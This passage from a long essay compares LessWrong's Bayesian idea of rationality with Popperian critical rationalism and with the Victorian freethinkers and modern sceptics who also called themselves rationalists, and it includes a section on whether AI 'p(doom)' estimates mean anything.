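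Yudkowsky also admits that he cannot defend his methods without using them, and he accepts this circularity. Miller thinks critics can avoid it. Assuming a conclusion cannot prove it, but if assuming a claim leads to a contradiction, that counts against the claim. Critics can therefore use logic to criticize logic, though this helps only with finding errors. Yudkowsky wants to know whether a method that has worked until now will work tomorrow, and Miller offers no grounds for expecting that it will.

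### Falsification as a case of updating

In the *Intuitive Explanation* that contains the breast-cancer example, Yudkowsky called Popper's philosophy of science "the old philosophy that the Bayesian revolution is currently dethroning". He argued that falsification is a special case of Bayesian updating.

Suppose you have a credence of 90% in a theory that gives some experimental result a 99% chance. Its only rival gives that result a 50% chance. Bayes' theorem then says what to believe after the experiment:

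- If the result appears: (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.891 / 0.941, or about 95%.
- If it does not appear: (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009 / 0.059, or about 15%.

A successful prediction raises the theory's probability by five percentage points, and a failed one lowers it by 75. In decibels, these changes are about +3 and −17. If the result had been certain under the theory, a failure would have reduced the theory's probability to zero, which is refutation in Popper's sense.

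Successful predictions count for less because a theorist cannot control how well other theories predict the same thing. Newton's theory of gravity had made a huge number of correct predictions, but Einstein's theory makes almost all of them too.

Yudkowsky also used probability theory to derive Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. If you start with 90% credence in a theory, the average of your two possible credences after an experiment, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each, must also be 90%. So if one outcome would raise your credence, the other has to lower it. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* recalls Popper's complaint that Freud's followers could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. Someone who counts both cases as support for Freud has broken this rule.

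Yudkowsky concluded that Popper was wrong to say there is no such thing as confirmation. Yudkowsky sees falsification as very strong evidence, but of the same kind as confirmation.

Popper's followers can reasonably reply that the example works because there is one rival, with a stated probability of 50%. In real science, "the theory is false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how probable they make the result. Yudkowsky admits that we cannot survey all the alternatives and concludes that this limits how confident anyone should be. A Popperian sees it as a reason not to use a probability at all.

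The Bayesian account does better when it is unclear what has failed. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected the equipment, and a loose cable turned out to be part of the cause. A Bayesian can justify their suspicion because faulty cables are much more common than exceptions to relativity. Miller advises scientists to use only unadventurous background assumptions when they test a bold theory, so that the blame for a failure is more likely to fall on the theory. That is sound advice for designing a test, but it doesn't help scientists decide how far to trust a surprising result.

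### Evidence that both theories predict

Popper had another argument against inductive probability, and he called its result "shattering". Martin and colleagues illustrate it with swans. They compare the theory that all swans are white with the theory that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. If every observation takes place in Raleigh, both theories predict every white swan, so Bayes' theorem multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Whichever theory was more probable at the start stays more probable by the same ratio.

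The short note *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from this that probabilistic induction is impossible. But the result shows only that the evidence from Raleigh cannot separate the two theories, and a Bayesian would agree. A Bayesian prefers the first theory because of the prior, and one swan from somewhere else would decide between them. A Popperian can't use the Raleigh swans to choose between the theories either, and would have to criticise the second on other grounds, such as its arbitrary exception.

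### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983) tried to prove a stronger claim in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They granted that evidence can raise a theory's probability, but argued that the rise is never inductive. Popper had by then been producing proofs against induction for more than 50 years.

Suppose someone rolls a die where you can't see it. H is the hypothesis that it shows a six, and you then learn E, that the number is even. H is logically equivalent to "H or E" and "H or not-E" taken together, because only a six makes both true.

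| Claim | True if the die shows | Probability before | Probability after learning E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| H or E | 2, 4 or 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| H or not-E | 1, 3, 5 or 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The probability of H rises by 1/6. That is the sum of a gain of 1/2 for "H or E" and a loss of 1/3 for "H or not-E". The first of these claims follows from E by logic alone, so Popper and Miller regarded its gain as deductive. They described the second as everything in H that goes beyond the evidence. If induction worked, they reasoned, E ought to support that part, but E always counts against it unless one of the probabilities involved is 0 or 1. The loss is equal to:

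[1 − P(E)] × [1 − P(H | E)]

For the die this is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Popper and Miller called the result "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability.

The arithmetic is correct, but the usual reply is that "H or not-E" is not the part of H that goes beyond E. Here, "H or not-E" is equivalent to "if the number is even, it is a six". Before you learn anything, any of the three odd numbers would make this statement trivially true. Learning that the number is even rules them out, so the statement's probability falls.

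H also has consequences that go beyond the evidence and are made more probable by it. If the die shows a six, the number is more than three. This does not follow from E, since the number could be two, or from "H or not-E", since the number could be one. Yet learning that the number is even raises the probability that it is more than three from 1/2 to 2/3.

According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, Popper and Miller accepted such examples as correct but denied that they mattered. They answered that evidence raises a claim's probability only if the two share some logical consequence. "Even" and "more than three", for example, both imply that the number is not one or three. They also challenged their critics to find a better description of the part of H that goes beyond E. Intellectual Mathematics objects that the first answer changes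 the subject and the second shifts the burden of proof. That seems fair, because the conclusion about induction depends on Popper and Miller's own description of that part. In *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* (2023), Miller still defends the underlying logic, maintaining that a statement asserts everything that follows from it, including claims of the form "this or that".

The philosopher Ellery Eells attacked the other half of the argument in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988) by comparing two cases with the same logical structure. In both, the probability of "H or not-E" falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In the first case, "H or E" rises from 0.7 to 1, so H gains 0.1. In the second, it rises from 0.9 to 1, so H loses 0.1. Logic guarantees that "H or E" ends at 1, but it does not determine where it began. The size of the gain in "H or E" therefore depends on what the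 person believed beforehand, which is the sort of thing Bayesians mean by induction.

A later post, *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), suggests that the theorem is close to trivial. If you split the support for H into two amounts and the first is larger than the total, the second must be negative. This would be true of any measure of support, probabilistic or not.

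Even if Popper and Miller were right that Bayesian updating is not "inductive", a gambler who learns that a die has landed on an even number should still assign a higher probability to six. They dispute only what updating achieves, so their argument is no reason to abandon the method.

### From Popper to Deutsch

In 2011 several admirers of Popper argued with members of LessWrong in a series of long threads. One LessWrong member had said that every system needs some foundations that cannot be questioned within it, and a Popperian replied that Popper's has none. A defender of Solomonoff induction instead cited a mathematical guarantee that if a computer program L bits long can express a rival method of prediction, Solomonoff's method will assign the actual observations at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the rival does, so it can never do worse by more than that fixed factor. This is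 an advantage, but it concerns only prediction, and the Popperians were mainly interested in explanation.

Many of them had come to Popper through David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. In a short 2014 blog post, *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, Deutsch argued that what scientists try to increase in their theories can't be a probability. If it were, a theory with probability q would have a negation with probability 1 − q, so the negation would usually have some of what scientists want. But Deutsch argued that it has none, because "The sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains something and "The sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing.

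Deutsch's second example is that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero. But together they contain most of what people know about fundamental physics. He expects better theories to replace both. He thinks science aims at explanations.

A Bayesian can reply that a credence measures how likely a claim is to be true, not how valuable the claim is. You can be nearly certain that general relativity predicts Mercury's orbit to within a tiny error and still doubt that the theory is exactly true. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a Bayesian who makes this reply also concedes that scientists can't decide which theories to look for from credences alone.

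### Deciding without credences

The standard Bayesian rule for decisions is to maximise expected utility. Miller admits that critical rationalism "has no well developed account" of decisions under risk or uncertainty. But he advises people to use scientific theories to rule out bad options, criticise the remaining ones as severely as possible, and prefer plans they can reverse if something goes wrong.

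Miller asks why someone with a headache should take aspirin if it cures 99% of headaches and macaroons made with mackerel and marmalade cure 2%. He points out that today's headache might be one of the 2% that the macaroons would cure, and that appealing to the long run doesn't help with a decision you make only once. He suggests that relying on the more frequent outcome is like buying insurance at the lower premium, but he has "grave doubts" about this explanation and asks his audience to tell him what is wrong with it.

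A Bayesian can easily handle the headache example, and this is probably the best argument for LessWrong's side. But the example is easy because the frequencies are known. It is harder to say how useful the method is when someone has to make up the numbers.

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher and co-host of the Popperian podcast *Increments*, raised this question in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (December 2020). He disputed the argument that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most because so many people may live then. He objected that its supporters compared guesses about the far future with figures that charities had measured, such as the effect of malaria nets, as though both were the same kind of number. He also argued that the set of possible futures is infinite, so nobody can calculate an expected value over it. Critics replied that people plan for tomorrow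 successfully, even though it could also go in infinitely many ways. This reply addresses the argument from infinity but not the objection to mixing guesses with measurements.

### Does a "probability of doom" mean anything?

The same disagreement has become public over "p(doom)", slang for a person's credence that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. In December 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%.

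Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. Deutsch calls attempts to do so "prophecy". On this view, what AI does to humanity will depend on ideas that people have not had yet, so any percentage someone puts on an outcome reflects only their mood.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Popper. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), they found no set of similar past events to count and no established theory from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' good records on ordinary questions are weak evidence of their skill with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely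 disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. Even if the first is right and the disasters are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the second will score slightly better. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records.

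Scott Alexander defended such numbers in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (February 2024). People already call things "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and he regards percentages as a clearer way to say the same thing. He also denied that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. In his view, someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a 50% chance, and so should someone who knows it is biased but has no idea which way. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts his own p(doom) at about 50%, argued the Bayesian side against Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg in November 2024, but neither side persuaded the other.

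Bayesians often explain a credence by the bets a person would accept, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. Even this bet is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's credence, because a person who expected to survive could treat the money as a loan at about 5.5% a year.

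This dispute mixes up whether a p(doom) estimate means anything with whether other people should rely on it. An estimate of 10% does mean something, since a person who holds it should take more precautions than someone at 0.01%. The sceptics have the better case on whether anyone else should rely on it. But governments still have to decide what to do about AI, which requires judging how serious the danger is even if they refuse to state a number.

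### Two groups of rationalists

Followers of Popper and Deutsch call themselves critical rationalists, "crit rats", or often just rationalists. They argue with LessWrong members on the same websites about many of the same subjects, so an outsider can easily mistake the two for one group.

They also use "rationality" differently. Taking Children Seriously, a parenting movement that Deutsch helped found, gives a Popperian definition in *Family discussions can be so interesting and fun*. By that definition, being rational includes judging an idea without regard to its source, so nobody dismisses a suggestion because it came from a four-year-old or accepts one because it came from a doctor. On LessWrong, the source counts as evidence, so if doctors are right about medicine more often than four-year-olds are, a doctor's medical opinion should change your credence more.

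Each side complains that the other misrepresents it. In *Ideas that should be taken more seriously by Less Wrong*, one commenter called Popper "obsolete" rather than wrong, saying that LessWrong had already absorbed his lessons. A Popperian replied that it plainly had not, and that people constantly misrepresented Popper by calling him a positivist, claiming that he relied on induction without admitting it, or reducing his philosophy to "falsificationism". The last complaint is only partly fair, since Miller himself uses that word for Popper's account of science and describes critical rationalism as its extension to all knowledge. In the 2011 threads, a Popperian accused Bayesians of an authoritarian wish to force people to follow rules, and one Bayesian replied that he forced only his own thoughts to follow them.

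## How does it differ from the secular and sceptical rationalist movement?

Popper also wrote for the Rationalist Press Association, a British publisher that used "rationalist" in another sense. The association was founded in 1899 to spread science and criticism of religion, and for much of the twentieth century a British "rationalist" was usually someone who had given up religious belief. The sceptics who investigate psychics and astrologers belong to the same tradition. Most people on LessWrong agree with these groups about God and astrology. They differ mainly over how much a person still has to learn after rejecting such beliefs.

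### A name for freethinkers

Victorians argued about what "rationalism" meant. *A History of “Rationalism” in Victorian Britain* (Bennett, 2015) traces the argument from the 1820s to the early twentieth century. In the 1820s, Anglican clergymen were complaining about the "rationalist" theology of German Protestants. By 1845, the freethinker George Jacob Holyoake had adopted the word for a book title.

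J. M. Robertson, in *Rationalism* (1912), complained that the term had too many senses to stand for any definite school. Francis Bacon had used it for physicians with preconceived ideas about disease. Others had used it for Christians who tried to make their doctrines look reasonable, and for German scholars who explained Biblical miracles as misunderstood natural events. The American philosopher William James had recently described rationalists as "tender-minded" people who go by principles and tend to be religious. Robertson wrote that most people in Britain used the word in almost the opposite sense, to mean a freethinker, someone who rejects revelation, a personal God and life after death.

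Like some LessWrong members a century later, Robertson looked for a better name. He rather liked "naturalist", but people would think of birds and insects. "Positivist" already belonged to the followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, and he didn't think the word was worth disputing. So he kept "rationalist" and used it in whatever sense it had in ordinary speech.

Christians had their own objection to the name "rationalist". In *Why "Rationalist"?* (republished in 2019), the Catholic writer Arnold Lunn called it "a stroke of genius", because anyone who calls his opponents rationalists seems to admit that he is against reason. The two sides disagreed about whether theism or atheism was more rational, and calling the atheists rationalists implied that atheism was.

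### The Rationalist Press Association

The association grew out of the London printing business of Charles Albert Watts. In 1890 some of his supporters formed a committee to help him spend the money that freethinkers sent him for propaganda. Over nine years the committee gave books to hundreds of public libraries and distributed about 50,000 free leaflets on moral teaching without religion. Its leading members then set up the larger association, which anyone over 21 could join with the board's approval for five shillings a year.

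The *Agnostic Annual* (1900), which Watts edited, printed the new body's definition of rationalism. It is the attitude that "unreservedly accepts the supremacy of reason" and tries to build a philosophy and an ethics that are "verifiable by experience" and do not rest on authority or arbitrary assumptions. The requirement of verification by experience separates this rationalism from that of Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz.

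The founders thought that most Protestants were already partly rationalist. Protestants doubted the miracles reported in their own day and read Buddhist and Muslim scriptures critically, but they made an exception for the Bible. The association wanted them to judge all these claims by the same standard. It said that reason and experience should decide which parts of Christianity were worth keeping. It declined to take sides on social and political questions.

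In 1937 the Dean of St Paul's objected in The Spectator's *Rationalism and Reason* that most past philosophers and theologians would have accepted the definition as their own ideal. Whether they met it depended on what counted as "arbitrary" and "verifiable". He had a point, since the definition doesn't exclude a believer who thinks the evidence favours God. In practice, though, people used "rationalist" to describe what someone had concluded as well as how he reasoned.

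The association's main achievement was making serious books cheap. According to Humanists UK, its reprints brought Charles Darwin, T. H. Huxley and John Stuart Mill to working-class readers, and its Thinker's Library published 140 volumes in the two decades from 1929. It also wanted schools to teach morality without religion. Membership peaked at more than 5,000 in 1959, when Bertrand Russell was president.

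By then the association's members were already moving towards the name "humanist". When the association renamed its magazine *The Humanist* in 1956, the biologist Julian Huxley welcomed the change because "humanism" made room for art and morality as well as science and reason. In January 2025 the association merged with Humanists UK, a charity for non-religious people. Humanists UK (2025) announced that March that it had taken over the magazine, now called *New Humanist*, and planned to relaunch the publisher as the Rationalist Press.

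Groups elsewhere still use the older name. Auckland had a Rationalist Association by 1884, according to Te Ara's *Atheism and secularism*, and New Zealand's present association still meets in the city at Rationalist House. In Australia, the Rationalist Society of Australia's *A 21st century worldview* describes rationalism as a combination of naturalism, humanism and rationality. It distinguishes this meaning from two others. One is the theory of knowledge of Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, which it says very few modern rationalists would accept. The other is "economic rationalism", a label for Australian government policies of the late 1980s and 1990s that critics said measured value only in money.

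### The sceptics

A group of academics and writers founded the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal in May 1976, at a meeting of the American Humanist Association near Buffalo, New York. Its first chairmen disagreed about its purpose. According to Skeptic magazine, the philosopher Paul Kurtz wanted a popular magazine to answer a "rising tide of irrationality", such as widespread belief in astrology. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wanted a more scholarly debate that included believers, and he soon left.

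Science Musings (1986), a newspaper column from the committee's tenth year, lists among its early members the astronomer Carl Sagan, the magician James Randi, an expert at detecting fraud, and the science writer Martin Gardner. The committee tried to improve paranormal research by criticising it, and to expose false or fraudulent claims. Now called the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, it returned to Buffalo for its June 2026 conference to mark the movement's fiftieth anniversary, according to NCAS's *Skeptical Eye* (2026), a local sceptics' newsletter.

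Gardner is the clearest link between this movement and LessWrong. LessWrong Wiki's *Traditional rationality* lists his book *Science: Good, Bad and Bogus*, alongside works by the physicist Richard Feynman, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and Popper, as the reading that forms a "Traditional Rationalist". The wiki describes such people as "fellow travelers" who can do better, and says that most of LessWrong's recruits come from among them.

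### What LessWrong thinks is missing

Yudkowsky's first complaint is that Traditional Rationality consists of social rules: people who want others to believe something must give them evidence, and a theory must make a bold prediction and risk refutation. In *No One Can Exempt You From Rationality's Laws* (October 2007), he grants that such rules are easy to pass on, because people are much better at spotting cheats than errors in abstract logic. But the rules invite a bad reply. A religious person whose beliefs lack evidence can answer that scientists cannot justify their belief in science either, and if giving evidence is a social obligation, it seems unfair to impose it on only one side.

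Yudkowsky answers that nobody can waive the need for evidence. If two engineers design equally bad engines, neither will work, and a refrigerator will not run without electricity even if everyone votes that it should.

The social rules suit the work of the older movements, because a sceptic who debates an astrologer in public needs some agreement about which of them has to produce the evidence. The rules are less useful to someone checking their own opinions alone.

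His second complaint is that the traditional rules let people keep a belief until somebody refutes it. *My Wild and Reckless Youth* gives an example from his own life. When he was young, he explained something that mystified him by supposing that neurons exploit quantum gravity. He was careful to make a prediction, which was that neurologists would one day find quantum effects in neurons. The traditional rules would have let him spend thirty years on the idea, as long as he gave it up when the test went against him.

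A Bayesian would have asked at once whether the known facts were any more likely if the idea was true than if it was false. They were not, so Yudkowsky had no reason to prefer the idea to "I don't know". He adds that he would have been much worse off without Traditional Rationality, which eventually helped him abandon the idea.

### A psychic answers ten questions

A test of a psychic shows the difference in numbers. Suppose she claims to answer yes-or-no questions about hidden cards correctly 80% of the time, whereas someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. A correct answer is therefore 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if her claim is true as if she is guessing, and a wrong answer is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Updating means multiplying the odds on her claim by 1.6 for every correct answer and by 0.4 for every wrong one.

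A sceptic starts with a one-in-a-million probability that a psychic's powers are real, the figure used in *Bayesian Reasoning in the Twilight Zone*, a statistics tutorial about a fortune-teller. A believer starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The psychic answers the first five questions correctly, then only one of the next five.

| | Sceptic's credence | Believer's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |
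| After five correct answers | about 1 in 95,000 | about 99% |
| After all ten, with six correct | about 1 in 2.3 million | about 79% |

Someone guessing would get the first five right only about 3% of the time, below the 5% threshold many researchers use for a "significant" result. A person who applied that threshold mechanically would have announced a discovery while the sceptic's credence was still tiny.

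By the same threshold, the full ten answers rule out neither guessing nor a real 80% psychic. A guesser would do at least this well 38% of the time, and a real 80% psychic would do this badly or worse 12% of the time. Since nobody has refuted the believer, the rule that Yudkowsky criticises lets her stay as confident as before, while the Bayesian rule requires her to lower her confidence from 90% to 79%.

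The example also shows a weakness in Yudkowsky's case. He wrote that the evidence determines a single correct probability, and a reader of *My Wild and Reckless Youth* replied that this would also require a single correct prior. The sceptic and the believer have seen the same ten answers and updated perfectly, yet they still disagree completely.

Other readers doubted that Traditional Rationality described anybody. One said they could not picture it "without using straw", meaning without setting up a straw man, because checking a hypothesis against known facts is part of ordinary science. Another pointed out that nobody could have given relativity a probability before Einstein thought of it, so scientists have to guess first.

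The older rationalists were also less crude than the label suggests. Robertson wrote in 1912 that a rationalist should listen candidly to every denial of his own convictions, and that philosophy has to sort beliefs into degrees of certainty. Modern sceptics use priors too. The neurologist Steven Novella argues in *Why Prior Probability Matters* that people must weigh how plausible a claim was before the study, and illustrates the point with a panel on extrasensory perception at one of the committee's conferences. Yudkowsky's criticism is fairest when applied to popular advice about science, which seldom tells readers how far to change their minds when a result is inconclusive.

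### Easy targets and hard ones

While sceptics mostly examine other people's claims, LessWrong's core essays are mostly about the reader's own mistakes. Yudkowsky has argued that mocking astrology and homeopathy proves very little about a person's judgement, because everyone in educated circles already mocks them. Atheism was once a better test, he thought, but it has become too respectable. He would give credit for rationality to people who defend a good idea that is unpopular or attack a bad one that is popular. His examples of ideas that sceptics dismissed too quickly included artificial intelligence and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

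The science writer John Horgan made a similar complaint to a sceptics' conference in 2016. In Scientific American's *Dear "Skeptics," Bash Homeopathy and Bigfoot Less, Mammograms and War More*, he told sceptics they spent their time on "soft targets". Wendy Grossman, who founded the British magazine *The Skeptic*, replied that sceptics' work varies by country, and that homeopathy is a serious matter where many people believe in it.

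Horgan and Yudkowsky agree that sceptics choose easy opponents, but they disagree about what sceptics should do instead. According to Grossman, Horgan's hard targets included excessive cancer screening, theories of multiple universes, and the Singularity, a predicted runaway advance in technology that usually involves superhuman AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had praised the biologist Richard Dawkins for refusing to laugh at the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

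Yudkowsky's method involves taking strange ideas seriously, which will sometimes lead people to believe false ones. In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong of "crackpot tendencies" and of being "against scientific rationality". Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) that nearly all of Hallquist's examples were Yudkowsky's opinions. He thought judging the community by them was as unfair as judging Planned Parenthood today by its founder Margaret Sanger's support for eugenics. This defends the other members, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's method separates good strange ideas from bad ones.

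The movements also work for different causes. The Australian society campaigns for a secular state, and its recent news covers religious instruction in Queensland's schools and the Christian content of services on Anzac Day, the national day of remembrance. The New Zealand Association of Rationalists and Humanists has recently taken up sex education and a bill against modern slavery. LessWrong has no comparable programme for public life, and its members are more likely to work on the risks of artificial intelligence or on effective charity.

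### Russell's two questions

Bertrand Russell came closest to LessWrong's definition. In an essay from *Sceptical Essays* (1928), reproduced on the website Scraps from the Loft, he called himself a rationalist and divided rationality into two questions, what a rational opinion is and what rational conduct is.

Russell wrote that a rational person takes account of all the relevant evidence. When certainty is impossible, they give most weight to the most probable opinion and keep the others in mind in case new evidence favours them. Rational conduct, in his view, means remembering all of one's desires instead of only the strongest one at the moment. He thought rationality was a matter of degree, and that it helps people to satisfy their desires, "whatever they may be". His accounts of rational opinion and rational conduct are recognisably the epistemic and instrumental rationality of Yudkowsky's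 essay, which came eighty years later.

Russell also worried about bias. He observed that one can usually predict a man's politics from the way he earns his living, and that a scientific paper on alcohol tends to reveal whether its author drinks. He hoped psychoanalysis would remedy this by making people aware of their hidden motives. Yudkowsky instead draws on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments on systematic errors in judgement. LessWrong's other addition is mathematics, since Russell's essay gives no rule for calculating how much weight an opinion deserves.

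The Rationalist Society of Australia now includes much of this in its own account of rationality. It says rational thinking involves the laws of probability and ways to reduce common errors, such as those caused by cultural bias and the limits of memory. It also says rational behaviour includes acting in ways likely to achieve one's goals, as well as treating other people as ends in themselves and looking after the environment. LessWrong's definition leaves such ethical commitments to a person's values.

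### Evans and the earlier rationalists

Many LessWrong members knew nothing about these predecessors. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, came across them in a biography of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. In 2021 he posted a collection of their magazine covers and articles, titled *The Rationalists of the 1950s (and before) also called themselves “Rationalists”*. He noted that both movements wrote about religion, the philosophy of science, ethics, evolution and psychology.

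Evans's best example is Haldane's 1947 essay "The Limitations of Rationalism". Haldane admitted that he could not follow a sufficiently complicated argument. He could factor 11,009 in his head, but nobody could do the same for a twenty-digit number with large factors. He expected machines to become as important to reasoning as microscopes were to the senses.

Another reader, who belonged to LessWrong and subscribed to *New Humanist*, was pleased to count as both kinds of rationalist. Someone familiar with the New Zealand association reported that its ageing members had begun to notice the LessWrong community and seemed to approve of it. Others thought Evans had overstated the similarity, because the forum no longer discussed religion much. One of them recalled that early LessWrong had been strongly atheist, but that after a while there seemed no point in continuing to talk about atheism.

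One commenter was troubled that the playwright George Bernard Shaw, another of the association's authors, had dismissed reports of famine in Soviet Ukraine, and wondered whether people with a similar philosophy might make equally terrible mistakes. Evans's readers also asked whether the earlier rationalists had cared about rationality itself or mainly about science, atheism and socialism. Evans thought Haldane, at least, had cared most about science.

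A later reviewer called the post "an interesting bag of facts" and could not tell whether Evans meant that the present community descends from the earlier one. There is little sign that LessWrong descends directly from the British association, which Evans had not heard of before he read the biography. The American sceptics' influence on LessWrong is easier to trace, through readers who grew up reading Martin Gardner.
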